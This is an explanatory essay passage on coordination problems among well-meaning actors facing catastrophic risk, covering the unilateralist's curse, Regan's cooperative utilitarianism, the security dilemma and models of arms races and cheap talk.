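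In the *meta-rationality* model, each actor corrects their own estimate without consulting anyone. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else acts, which presumably means the others judged the action harmful. The actor should therefore judge the action's value assuming that their own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. In one worked case, with errors of the same size as before and true values that vary around zero, each of two actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With a true value of −1, this would cut the chance that at least one of four actors wrongly goes ahead from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. They would also miss some good opportunities, since an action worth +1 would go ahead about 94 percent of the time instead of almost always.

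In the *moral deference* model, the actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistically, people could defer to existing laws, hold a majority vote, or follow the likely result of a vote without holding one. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

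For five actors and a true value of −1, the methods compare as follows:

| How five actors decide | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
| They pool their estimates and follow the average | 1% |

It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they judged it harmful and so never developed them. If only those able to act could vote, a country that had refused to build a dangerous technology would have no say over its use, and the vote would favor the optimists. National laws have a similar weakness, because a project that most countries forbid can still go ahead in the country that views it most favorably.

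### How far people can correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational, benevolent people could use the meta-rationality model to avoid the curse without communicating. But they doubt that real people could do the calculation, which requires estimating how many others could act and how often those others make mistakes.

Even if every actor calculated perfectly, a substantial risk would remain. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simple case in which each actor sees a green light if the action seems good and a red one if it seems bad. The lights are right 75 percent of the time, and good and bad actions are equally common and matter equally. If there are five actors and each acts on every green light, a bad action goes ahead 76 percent of the time. Actors who understand the curse but can't consult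 each other do best by each ignoring a green light at random a little over half the time, since no good action would ever go ahead if they all ignored every one. A bad action then still goes ahead 43 percent of the time, and the group misses a good one 14 percent of the time. If the actors could talk to each other and take a majority vote, they would get each kind wrong only about 10 percent of the time.

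### Whether the curse has done more good than harm

Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better off if everyone in the past had followed their principle. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought Daniel Ellsberg shouldn't leak them, but he did, and they revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. The 2013 version admits that the principle could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing for the argument.

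*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, as examples of unilateral action that did good. It argues that loyalty, habit and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires. If so, a deliberate effort to conform would overcorrect.

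Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past scholars may have deferred so much that the curse brought them closer to the right balance. They think this deference has since weakened, at least in science. In the 2013 version, they also suggest that humanity may simply have been lucky. Its many gambles on new ideas may have amounted to one large bet on science, and winning that bet does not show that it was wise to make.

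Some of the famous cases also fit the model badly. The Church and Galileo disagreed about what was good for people, not just about their estimates, and so did slaveholders and Tubman. These cases show the value of defying people with bad aims, which is compatible with caution among people with good ones. More importantly for omnicide, the record contains only mistakes that humanity survived. Several readers of the LessWrong essay argued that technology now makes mistakes global and irreversible, though another replied that people in every age could have said the same. The objection is a convincing defense of scientific and political dissent, but a much weaker defense of acting alone where a single error could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

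Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the problem without requiring anyone to be perfectly rational. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong also thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, since governments are used to negotiating about such things.

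Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme but unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, so his reassurance applies least to the technologies that might cause omnicide. Leaded gasoline did great harm partly because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution. Scientists have reviewed research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, but with methods designed for ordinary laboratory risks. Because there is so little data on extreme events, experts must rely on models and can reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

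### Dangers that nobody sees

Voting and pooling estimates work because people make different mistakes. If all five actors rely on the same faulty calculation, their five opinions are worth no more than one, and a unanimous vote will not protect them.

Bostrom calls a danger of this kind "surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. The term covers any technology with a hidden risk that causes its discovery to lead, by default, to accidental devastation. People could cause such a disaster without being malicious or unusually careless if they examined the technology as responsible people normally would but wrongly decided that its benefits outweighed its risks.

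Physicists faced a possible danger of this kind during the Second World War. In July 1942, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others met at Berkeley, where, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they discussed how to produce nuclear fusion. That year Teller thought of the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the surrounding air or water to temperatures like those at the center of the sun and start a fusion reaction there. To spread, the reaction would have to release energy faster than the heated gas lost it. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the bomb project, informed his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this.

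The physicists' confidence is hard to judge from what they said later. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question. But Konopinski's 1946 report, as Bostrom notes, concluded that there was no reasonable expectation that the reaction would spread, then called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

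American scientists got a different calculation wrong before Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but that range did not allow for a mistake in the physics, and the actual yield was 15.

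Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the conclusion of a calculation with a large margin of safety can still hold despite an error that would ruin a prediction of yield. Still, it shows why a tiny calculated risk should not be taken at face value. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious flaw. If the true chance in those flawed cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

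More caution could help, especially if scientists outside the project checked its assumptions. But Bostrom observes that a careful first developer will not protect the world for long if less careful ones soon acquire the same technology.

### When the danger is known

Bostrom also imagines that the wartime calculations had come out differently. The physicists find a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, and they would need ten more years of study to know whether it will. They would presumably want humanity to wait at least that long, but they would also fear that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 percent risk. They might therefore decide to test their own bomb to keep him from having the only one.

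If the test then destroyed the world, it would be an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. But the physicists would not have misjudged the danger, because they knew the odds. Bostrom attributes a disaster to misjudgment if the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate, because they all mistakenly thought the benefits outweighed the risk, and to a coordination problem if they would all have preferred to wait but could not rely on each other to do so.

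Better physics would not have solved that problem. Whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the air does not depend on who sets it off, so if Germany was certain to test a bomb, American restraint would not have reduced the danger. If there was an even chance that Germany would test one, restraint would have cut the risk only from 1 percent to half a percent, while leaving a German monopoly possible. The same reasoning can tempt benevolent rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes AI developers who hurry because each believes the others would be less safe.

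Misjudgment and failed coordination can be hard to separate. Rotblat broke his silence because he feared a German bomb, and later decided he had overestimated the threat. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed with Hitler the possibility of a runaway reaction, and Bostrom notes that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. So in the imagined version, both sides might have been willing to wait, but the Americans went ahead because they had no way of knowing that.

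## People with the same aim who fail to act together

Bostrom's wartime physicists feared what the other side would do with a bomb. But people who share the same aim and understand the consequences of each of their options can still end up with a result they all consider second best.

The philosopher Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers show how good the world as a whole will be:

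| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell has only one number because benevolent people would rank the outcomes identically, and both would pick the 10 if they could. Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 0 instead of 6, so he did the best he could, given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof, but they could have reached 10 if both had pushed.

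Both pushing and neither pushing are equilibria, as in the assurance game between two benevolent countries.

Regan aimed his example at act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the person would have had better consequences. By that standard, Whiff and Poof act rightly if both push and also if neither does. Regan thinks the same problem arises in many cases of voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources.

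### When selfish people would do better

Benevolence can even create this problem where selfish people would not have it. Imagine two shops on a quiet street whose owners must decide whether to stay open late. If both do, the street becomes lively and both gain. If only one does, it mostly takes the other's customers. A's payoff comes first:

| | B stays open | B closes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | 5, 5 | 4, −4 |
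| **A closes** | −4, 4 | 3, 3 |

A selfish owner stays open whatever the other does, because staying open yields 5 rather than −4 if the other is open, and 4 rather than 3 if the other is closed. Both therefore stay open and reach the best result. Benevolent owners look at the totals, which are 10 if both stay open, 0 if only one does and 6 if neither does, the same as in the Whiff and Poof example. A benevolent owner who expects the other to close will close too, to avoid ruining a neighbor, and both may stay closed permanently.

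For the worse equilibrium to appear, each owner only has to care about the other's income more than a seventh as much as their own. Staying open alone is then worth less to them than both closing. In the prisoner's dilemma, benevolence removes the problem instead, so whether it helps depends on the payoffs.

### Trying to reason a way out

It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who knew each other to be so, would choose as if they had planned together. Regan agrees that pushing is in some sense obvious, but not because of act-utilitarianism. An act-utilitarian does whatever is best given the other person's choice, and so has reason to push only if the other will.

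Whiff might instead treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing a value of 3, so he pushes, and Poof does the same. But this method works only with certain payoffs. If Whiff pushing alone produced 5 instead of 0, Whiff would expect 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. Whiff would therefore push alone, and they would get 5, which is less than if neither had pushed.

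They also can't rely on their situations being identical. In another of Regan's examples, the world is worth 3 if both people push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they assume that they must act alike, both will push and get 3. To get 4, only one of them must push, and nothing in their situations determines which one.

### What Regan proved

Regan wanted a moral theory to offer two guarantees. Anyone who follows it should produce the best result they can in their circumstances, whatever others do. And if everyone follows it, they should produce the best result they can as a group. He proved that no theory can offer both if it only specifies which acts a person may perform, such as pushing or not pushing.

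The proof uses the original table. Suppose a theory of this kind offers the first guarantee. If Poof does not push, the theory must require Whiff not to push, because pushing would produce 0 instead of 6. For the same reason, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff does not. So when neither pushes, both have done everything the theory requires, and the result is 6. The theory therefore lacks the second guarantee.

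In this example, a rule of always pushing would offer the second guarantee but not the first, because someone who followed it while the other person refused to push would get 0. A perfect method for working out the right act would not help either. Whiff and Poof could both apply it without error, learn that not pushing was right given what the other was doing, and continue not to push.

The proof shows that benevolent people can each act rightly and still get the worse result. It does not show that they usually will, and they also satisfy act-utilitarianism if both push.

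### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, also governs how people decide. Each person should first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behavior of non-cooperators as given. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff is the only cooperator, and he rightly leaves his button alone. If both are cooperators, each must recognize the other as one and push. Whiff and Poof can no longer both follow the theory while leaving their buttons alone.

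Cooperation requires true beliefs about the other person as well as good motives. Poof might want to cooperate but wrongly think that Whiff is selfish. He might know that Whiff means well but think that Whiff has misunderstood the table, or that Whiff takes *him* for selfish. A mistake at any of these levels can stop both from pushing. Regan requires only that people get the basic beliefs right and have no false ones at higher levels, not that they hold an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

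People can get a good result without cooperating. Suppose Poof believes that Whiff is selfish and mistakenly expects to profit from pushing. Poof will push, and Whiff will push too if he works out what Poof is doing. They get the 10 through a lucky error, and may not get it next time. Regan's guarantee covers only people who meet all his conditions, and a person can be entirely benevolent without meeting them.

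### The altruist's dilemma

In *Doing Our “Best”?*, the philosopher Max Khan Hayward describes a larger group with the same problem. Henry, a new graduate, wants to do as much good as he can and thinks certain political reforms would help people most. He consults an imaginary organization called Doing the Best We Can. Its advisers agree, but point out that the reforms would need the efforts of many people, who probably won't join in. They tell him to earn a good salary and give to effective charities instead.

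Henry accepts this until he realizes that many of his classmates, the people most likely to have joined him, have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the reforms would have had a good chance, and Henry thinks the result would have been better than all their donations. The advisers' prediction was sound for each graduate separately, but they helped make it true by giving them all the same advice.

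Assigning even odds to everyone else's choice makes the problem worse. Suppose the reforms need 80 of 100 graduates. A graduate who gives each of the other 99 an even chance of joining will calculate that, even with their own help, the chance of success is about one in a billion. If all 100 reason this way, they will all choose charity.

Game theorists such as Michael Bacharach have proposed *team reasoning* as a solution. Each person asks what the group should do and then does their part, rather than asking what they should do given what the others will probably do. If they reasoned this way, Whiff and Poof would both push, and the graduates would all go into politics.

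But Hayward sees that team reasoning faces the same problem, because it produces the best result only if enough others use it. A graduate who reasons this way alone wastes a career, and if each graduate waits to see whether the others will do it, nobody starts. Hayward concludes that people can legitimately do their best either as individuals or as members of a group, and that neither way always takes priority. He would reconcile the two by changing society so that people expect cooperation from each other in certain situations. A graduate who can count on the others then has reason to join them both as an individual and as a member of the group.

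Hayward's story responds to the effective altruism movement, whose defenders reply that if political reform does the most good, their principles already favor it. Hayward answers that how much good reform would do depends partly on what people with those principles decide. This is persuasive when reform depends almost entirely on like-minded people, but less so when it also faces determined opponents, because the advisers may then be right to be pessimistic even if every graduate joins.

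### Whether they can simply talk

The natural reply to all these examples is that people who want the same thing can talk and agree on a plan. It seems Whiff and Poof could do this in about a minute.

Regan answers that even if Whiff and Poof can agree freely and easily, success is not guaranteed. Suppose they agree to push and then go back to their buttons. The outcomes in the table are still the same, so Whiff should keep the agreement only if Poof does. The agreement helps only if it makes each more confident that the other will push. It might not do that in a society where people generally ignored agreements, and keeping one promise would do little to change the custom.

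This point about act-utilitarianism is sound, but it is a weak reason to doubt that talking works in practice. Most people live among others who usually keep their word. Whiff also doesn't need much confidence that Poof will push. If the chance of that is *p*, pushing is worth 10*p* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push whenever *p* is above 37.5 percent. Hearing "I'll push if you will" from a friend would probably be enough.

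The worse the result of acting alone, the more confident each person must be that the other will act. If pushing alone produced −100 instead of 0, Whiff would need to be more than 91 percent sure that Poof would push. A conversation might still make Whiff that confident, but it would have to be clear, and Whiff would need good reason to rely on Poof.

Sometimes people with the same aim cannot discuss what to do. Regan discusses a country of 1,000 people under a dictator, who will fall if 500 rise up together. A smaller revolt will fail and its members will die, and the secret police will kill anyone who tries to organize a revolt. If nobody rebels, each person has done the best they could, given that the others stayed home. The philosopher Jan Narveson suggested that somebody could start the revolt by running through the streets with a gun. But if everyone wants to do what is best and believes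 that most of the others are selfish and a few are stupid, they would presumably think the person with the gun was one of the stupid ones.

People may also fail to coordinate because they must choose before they can reach each other. Regan adds that if the benefit of coordinating is small, arranging it may not be worth the effort. Neither problem arises when a few people can discuss a decision at leisure, but large groups often face both.

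Talking also does not make anyone more competent. Poof may sincerely agree to the best plan but misunderstand what it requires, or his finger may slip. In a larger group, these small risks add up. Suppose 100 people must all push to get the 10, any partial effort produces 0, and each person manages to push 99 percent of the time. The plan will succeed only about 37 percent of the time, so its expected value is about 3.7. If leaving the buttons alone takes no skill, the group should do that and accept the 6, however much its members trust each other's motives.

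### Whether converging values would help

If people's values became more alike, they would have less to fight over. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers this as one way to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example of such competition is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

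Assadi describes several ways in which values might converge:

- People may disagree mainly about facts. A socialist and a conservative might both want the public to prosper, and come closer together as social science improves.
- If there are objective moral truths, people may gradually discover them, as they have discovered truths about physics.
- Even without such truths, people who thought carefully enough about their own values might reach similar conclusions.

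Greater wealth could also reduce conflict between selfish people. A rich country has more for a rival to steal, but people who are already rich care less about each additional dollar. Assadi thinks this could make compromise easier, but warns that it depends on present human psychology, which may change.

Shared values would solve some serious problems. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting, but the weaker country might fear that the stronger would use its larger share to demand more. If both cared equally about everyone, the stronger country would have no selfish reason to demand more.

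But Assadi's argument requires values that give people a common goal, so that whatever benefits the group also benefits each member by their own standards. Similar desires are not enough, since two rulers who each want to govern the same territory are still enemies. Even with a common goal, according to a footnote in the paper, people may have trouble sharing information or overseeing joint work, and this could be serious enough to leave the future uncoordinated. Whiff and Poof already have a common goal, so further convergence of their values would not help them.

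People would also have to know that their values had converged. If two former rivals both became benevolent but each still thought the other selfish, they could make the mistakes that Regan describes. Better lie detectors might help, and Assadi suggests that future artificial decision-makers might be able to reveal more of their intentions than humans can. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident which effect will be stronger.

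## Arming out of fear when both sides want peace

Two governments can each prefer peace and still arm against each other, because neither can be sure what the other wants. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz called this problem the "security dilemma". *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

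Private citizens seldom face this problem because they can protect themselves in ways that don't threaten others, such as putting bars on their windows. Britain did face it before the First World War. It needed a fleet that could protect its shipping, but any such fleet could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany intended its navy for use against them, but overlooked how much their own navy threatened Germany.

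Jervis describes the situation as a stag hunt, the assurance game in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. A government may doubt that its rival understands this, or fear that its rival has the same doubt about it. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so a rival that sincerely wants peace today may have different leaders in ten years. Some officials do not consider mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favored building and did not mention the possibility that neither would.

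The dilemma gets worse when officials assume their own peacefulness is obvious. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Officials who believe this are likely to take a rival's objections as evidence that it is planning aggression. But governments can make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, the British treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they blamed the previous war on needless hostility. A government that understands the security dilemma still has to work out whether its rival is afraid or aggressive.

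### Why fear does not always lead to war

Jervis asks why, given these dangers, we are not all dead. Much of his answer is that states can usually survive misplaced trust. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, but a well-fed one can risk waiting for the stag. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs.

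Whether a state's efforts to protect itself alarm others also depends on weapons. If defending territory is easier than taking it, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe. If others can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, it can protect itself without alarming them at all. In 1914, the continental powers believed that whoever attacked first would gain a decisive advantage. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns made defense far stronger. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, although war might have broken out anyway.

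This is only modestly reassuring about omnicide. States can risk trusting each other when they would survive being wrong, but they could not recover from an attack with the weapons that matter most here.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on. Either might fire in self-defense against somebody who only wanted to defend himself.

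It seems that a small initial fear could grow at each step of this reasoning. Schelling tried to show this mathematically and at first could not. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. Attacking becomes the better choice only if the other side's chance of an irrational attack is above 50 percent, and then both attack. Below that level, thinking about each other's fears does not make either side more likely to attack.

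The spiral returns when Schelling adds imperfect warning systems. For a given budget, making a system less likely to miss a real attack usually makes it more likely to raise a false alarm. A government that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to accept more false alarms too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments may settle down or keep growing, even if both governments are rational and neither wants a war.

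### When striking first is safe

Bostrom's "safe first strike" is the hardest case for the hope that a shared wish for peace will be enough. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, particularly missiles on submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track, each nuclear explosion destroyed other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. In that world, the side that struck first would survive fairly well, or at least expect to, while the other would be destroyed.

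A made-up example shows how little fear this would take. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking an unsuspecting rival at −1, a simultaneous exchange at −50 and being struck first at −100. It prefers peace even to an easy victory. Yet it does better to strike if it thinks the chance of its rival striking is more than about 2 percent. If the rival has the same values, each will hold back only if it is at least about 98 percent sure that the other will too.

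Bostrom's "easy nukes" are dangerous because a few people have very unusual motives, but a safe first strike would tempt ordinary leaders who wanted to protect their own countries. It could also change their preferences. The economists Baliga and Sjöström point out that a large advantage from striking first may turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would attack even if it were certain that its rival would not.

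### How a small fear can make an arms race certain

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a different way for fear to spread, without false alarms. In their model, two sides decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. One side's payoffs are:

| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Side arms** | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| **Side does not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

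Here *c* is the side's cost of arming, *µ* is the gain from being ahead, and *d* is the loss from being behind. The cost can be moral and political as well as financial. If *c* is larger than *µ* but smaller than *d*, the side wants to arm only if its rival does. Each side knows its own cost, but only how likely each of its rival's possible costs, or "types", is. A type with a cost below *µ* is a committed armer, for whom arming is a dominant strategy.

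If *q* is the chance that the rival arms, a side gains by arming when

*c* < (1 − *q*)*µ* + *qd*.

Suppose a side gains 1 by arming alone and loses 10 by being unarmed against an armed rival. It then arms if its cost of arming is below 1 + 9*q*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to the rival arming. If costs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 9, only sides with costs below 1, or 1.2 percent of the total, would arm whatever they expected the rival to do.

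Every other type must allow for that 1.2 percent chance, which raises the threshold for arming from 1 to 1.11. Types with costs between 1 and 1.11 therefore arm as well, so 2.6 percent of types now arm. That raises the threshold again, and with these numbers it rises by a ninth each time:

| Rounds of reasoning | Arm if cost is below | Share of types that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.6% |
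| 5 | 1.69 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 24% |
| 15 | 4.86 | 49% |
| 20 | 8.23 | 90% |
| 21 | 9.14 | 100% |

Both sides can work through all these rounds of reasoning before either builds anything. In the only equilibrium, everyone arms. Each side then loses its own amount, 4.95 on average, when both could have lost 0 by not arming. Even committed armers would have preferred mutual restraint.

If costs are instead spread evenly from 0.9 to 12, about 18 percent of types would never arm, because arming would cost them more than the 10 they would lose by falling behind. The cascade begins in the same way, but each rise in the threshold is only 81 percent as large as the one before. The threshold stops rising at 1.43, with about 5 percent of types arming. A moderate change in the range of possible governments therefore makes peace likely where an arms race had been certain.

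These ranges differ slightly from the paper's, where costs start at zero and always stay below *d*. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of types with a cost below *c*. They call this the multiplier condition. It holds, for example, if costs are spread evenly from zero to 9 and *d* is still 10. A race is then certain however small the gain from arming alone, even if that gain were 0.001 and only one type in 9,000 were a committed armer.

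Schelling's first model produced no such cascade because both sides had a known threshold of 50 percent, and a small fear fell well short of it. Baliga and Sjöström's model includes types that would almost arm anyway, others that need slightly more reason to, and so on without a gap. If each side knew the other's cost was close to 5, a 1 percent chance of facing a committed armer would not make either side arm.

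### How seriously to take the cascade

The result is certain only if both sides reason much further than officials normally do. In the first illustration, a government that stopped after three rounds of reasoning would arm only if its cost was below 1.37, which is true of about 6 percent of types. But governments that watch each other arm over several years might reach the same result without elaborate reasoning. The model includes only one decision, so we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

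Baliga and Sjöström note that the cascade cannot happen if either side's preferences are common knowledge. In the first illustration, suppose that side A's cost of arming is public and above 1.11, as it is for 97 percent of types. The 1.2 percent chance that side B is a committed armer is not enough to make A arm. B can work this out, so it has no reason to arm out of fear, though it will still arm if it is a committed armer.

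Better intentions would help too. If both sides in the illustration were benevolent, valuing each other's payoffs equally with their own, no type would arm against a rival it expected to hold back. Even the type with the lowest cost would arm only if it thought its rival was more than 55 percent likely to be arming. The cascade would then not start, provided that both sides knew of each other's benevolence. However, as in the earlier assurance game, two benevolent governments would still arm if each expected the other to.

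### Why costless talk can help

The paper's second result is much more hopeful. Sending each other messages before deciding whether to arm can help the two sides avoid a race. This is true even though the messages are "cheap talk", meaning that sending one has no direct consequences and binds nobody, and even a committed armer would promise peace to keep its rival unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that the simplest arrangement still fails. If all the types more inclined to arm said "Hawk" and all the others said "Dove", a race would still be certain.

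An arrangement that works divides the types into three groups. "Very tough" types, including every committed armer, have the lowest costs, "fairly tough" types have slightly higher ones, and "normal" types have the highest. Fairly tough types say "Hawk", while both normal and very tough types say "Dove". What happens next depends on the two messages:

- If both say "Hawk", neither arms.
- If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm.
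- If both say "Dove", normal types hold back and very tough types arm.

Nobody gains by sending a different message. A normal type that said "Hawk" would end up in more arms races. A very tough type wants to arm against an unarmed rival, and saying "Dove" gives it the best chance of doing so. A fairly tough type mainly wants to avoid a mismatch, and saying "Hawk" ensures that both sides do the same thing.

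An exchange of "Dove" messages rules out the fairly tough types, whose costs lie between those of the very tough and normal types. This stops the cascade, which needs types with every level of cost in between. Either side could still be very tough, but if very tough types are rare enough, a normal type does better to take that risk.

In the earlier case, costs are spread evenly from zero to 9, the gain from arming alone is 0.001, and a race is certain without talk. With these numbers, the paper's equations imply that about 3 percent of types are very tough, 0.4 percent are fairly tough and the rest are normal. About 93 percent of the time neither side arms, about 6 percent of the time one side arms alone, and about 1 percent of the time both arm. As the gain from arming alone shrinks toward zero, so does the chance of a race.

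This is probably the best reply an optimist has to the argument from fear. The cascade makes good intentions look useless because everyone arms even though almost everyone prefers mutual restraint. But if the same people can talk, they can nearly always avoid a race without any change in their intentions. They don't need a world government to enforce what they say, and they don't even have to be honest, since very tough types lie in this equilibrium.

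Still, the result shows only that talk *can* work. The two sides might ignore each other's messages, and the model has another equilibrium, with informative messages, in which both sides stay unarmed only about half the time. Any arrangement that sometimes prevents a race must also let committed armers sometimes exploit peaceful rivals by arming alone, because committed armers would never reveal themselves if doing so prompted their rivals to arm. A 6 percent chance that one side arms alone may be acceptable for battleships, but not for a weapon that lets its owner destroy the other side. Talk also cannot prevent false alarms, which come from faulty warnings rather than doubts about motives.

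Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each strategy. Before the First World War, Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday", or pause in building warships, but Germany took a hawkish line and the naval arms race continued. In 1935, Hitler accepted a naval agreement that limited his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases make the strategies plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because it is easier to tell who was sincere once the outcome is known.

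### The fear of starting a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a rival has no time to respond. In reality, a government that arms in secret this year may face an armed rival next year. Balsgaard (2016) therefore repeats their game indefinitely in *Arms Races and War* and finds that fear can also encourage restraint.

A committed armer with a cost of 0.95 in the earlier illustration gains 0.05 in the first year by arming alone. But if its rival then arms and both must pay to keep up every year after that, it loses 0.95 a year. It will therefore hold back unless it cares almost nothing about the future. Balsgaard shows that peace can be an equilibrium when each side threatens to respond in this way, and suggests that this helps explain why far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than people once predicted. There are other explanations, and we can't tell which is right from the small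 number of nuclear states.

Balsgaard also finds that increasing the share of pacifist states, which never arm whatever others do, can make cooperation less likely. An aggressive state has less to fear from starting a race if its rival probably won't respond. In the single-decision illustration, by contrast, types that would never arm helped to stop the cascade. Both effects can occur, because peaceful states calm nervous rivals, but a state known never to respond may tempt an aggressive one. Balsgaard's argument therefore counts only against unconditional restraint.

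A threat to respond later works only if the victim survives to carry it out. It gives no protection in Bostrom's imagined world, where the first strike destroys the other side. The same is true of any weapon that gives a permanent advantage to whoever builds it first.

### Signals that cost something

A government that wants peace can go beyond talk by doing something an aggressor would not want to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

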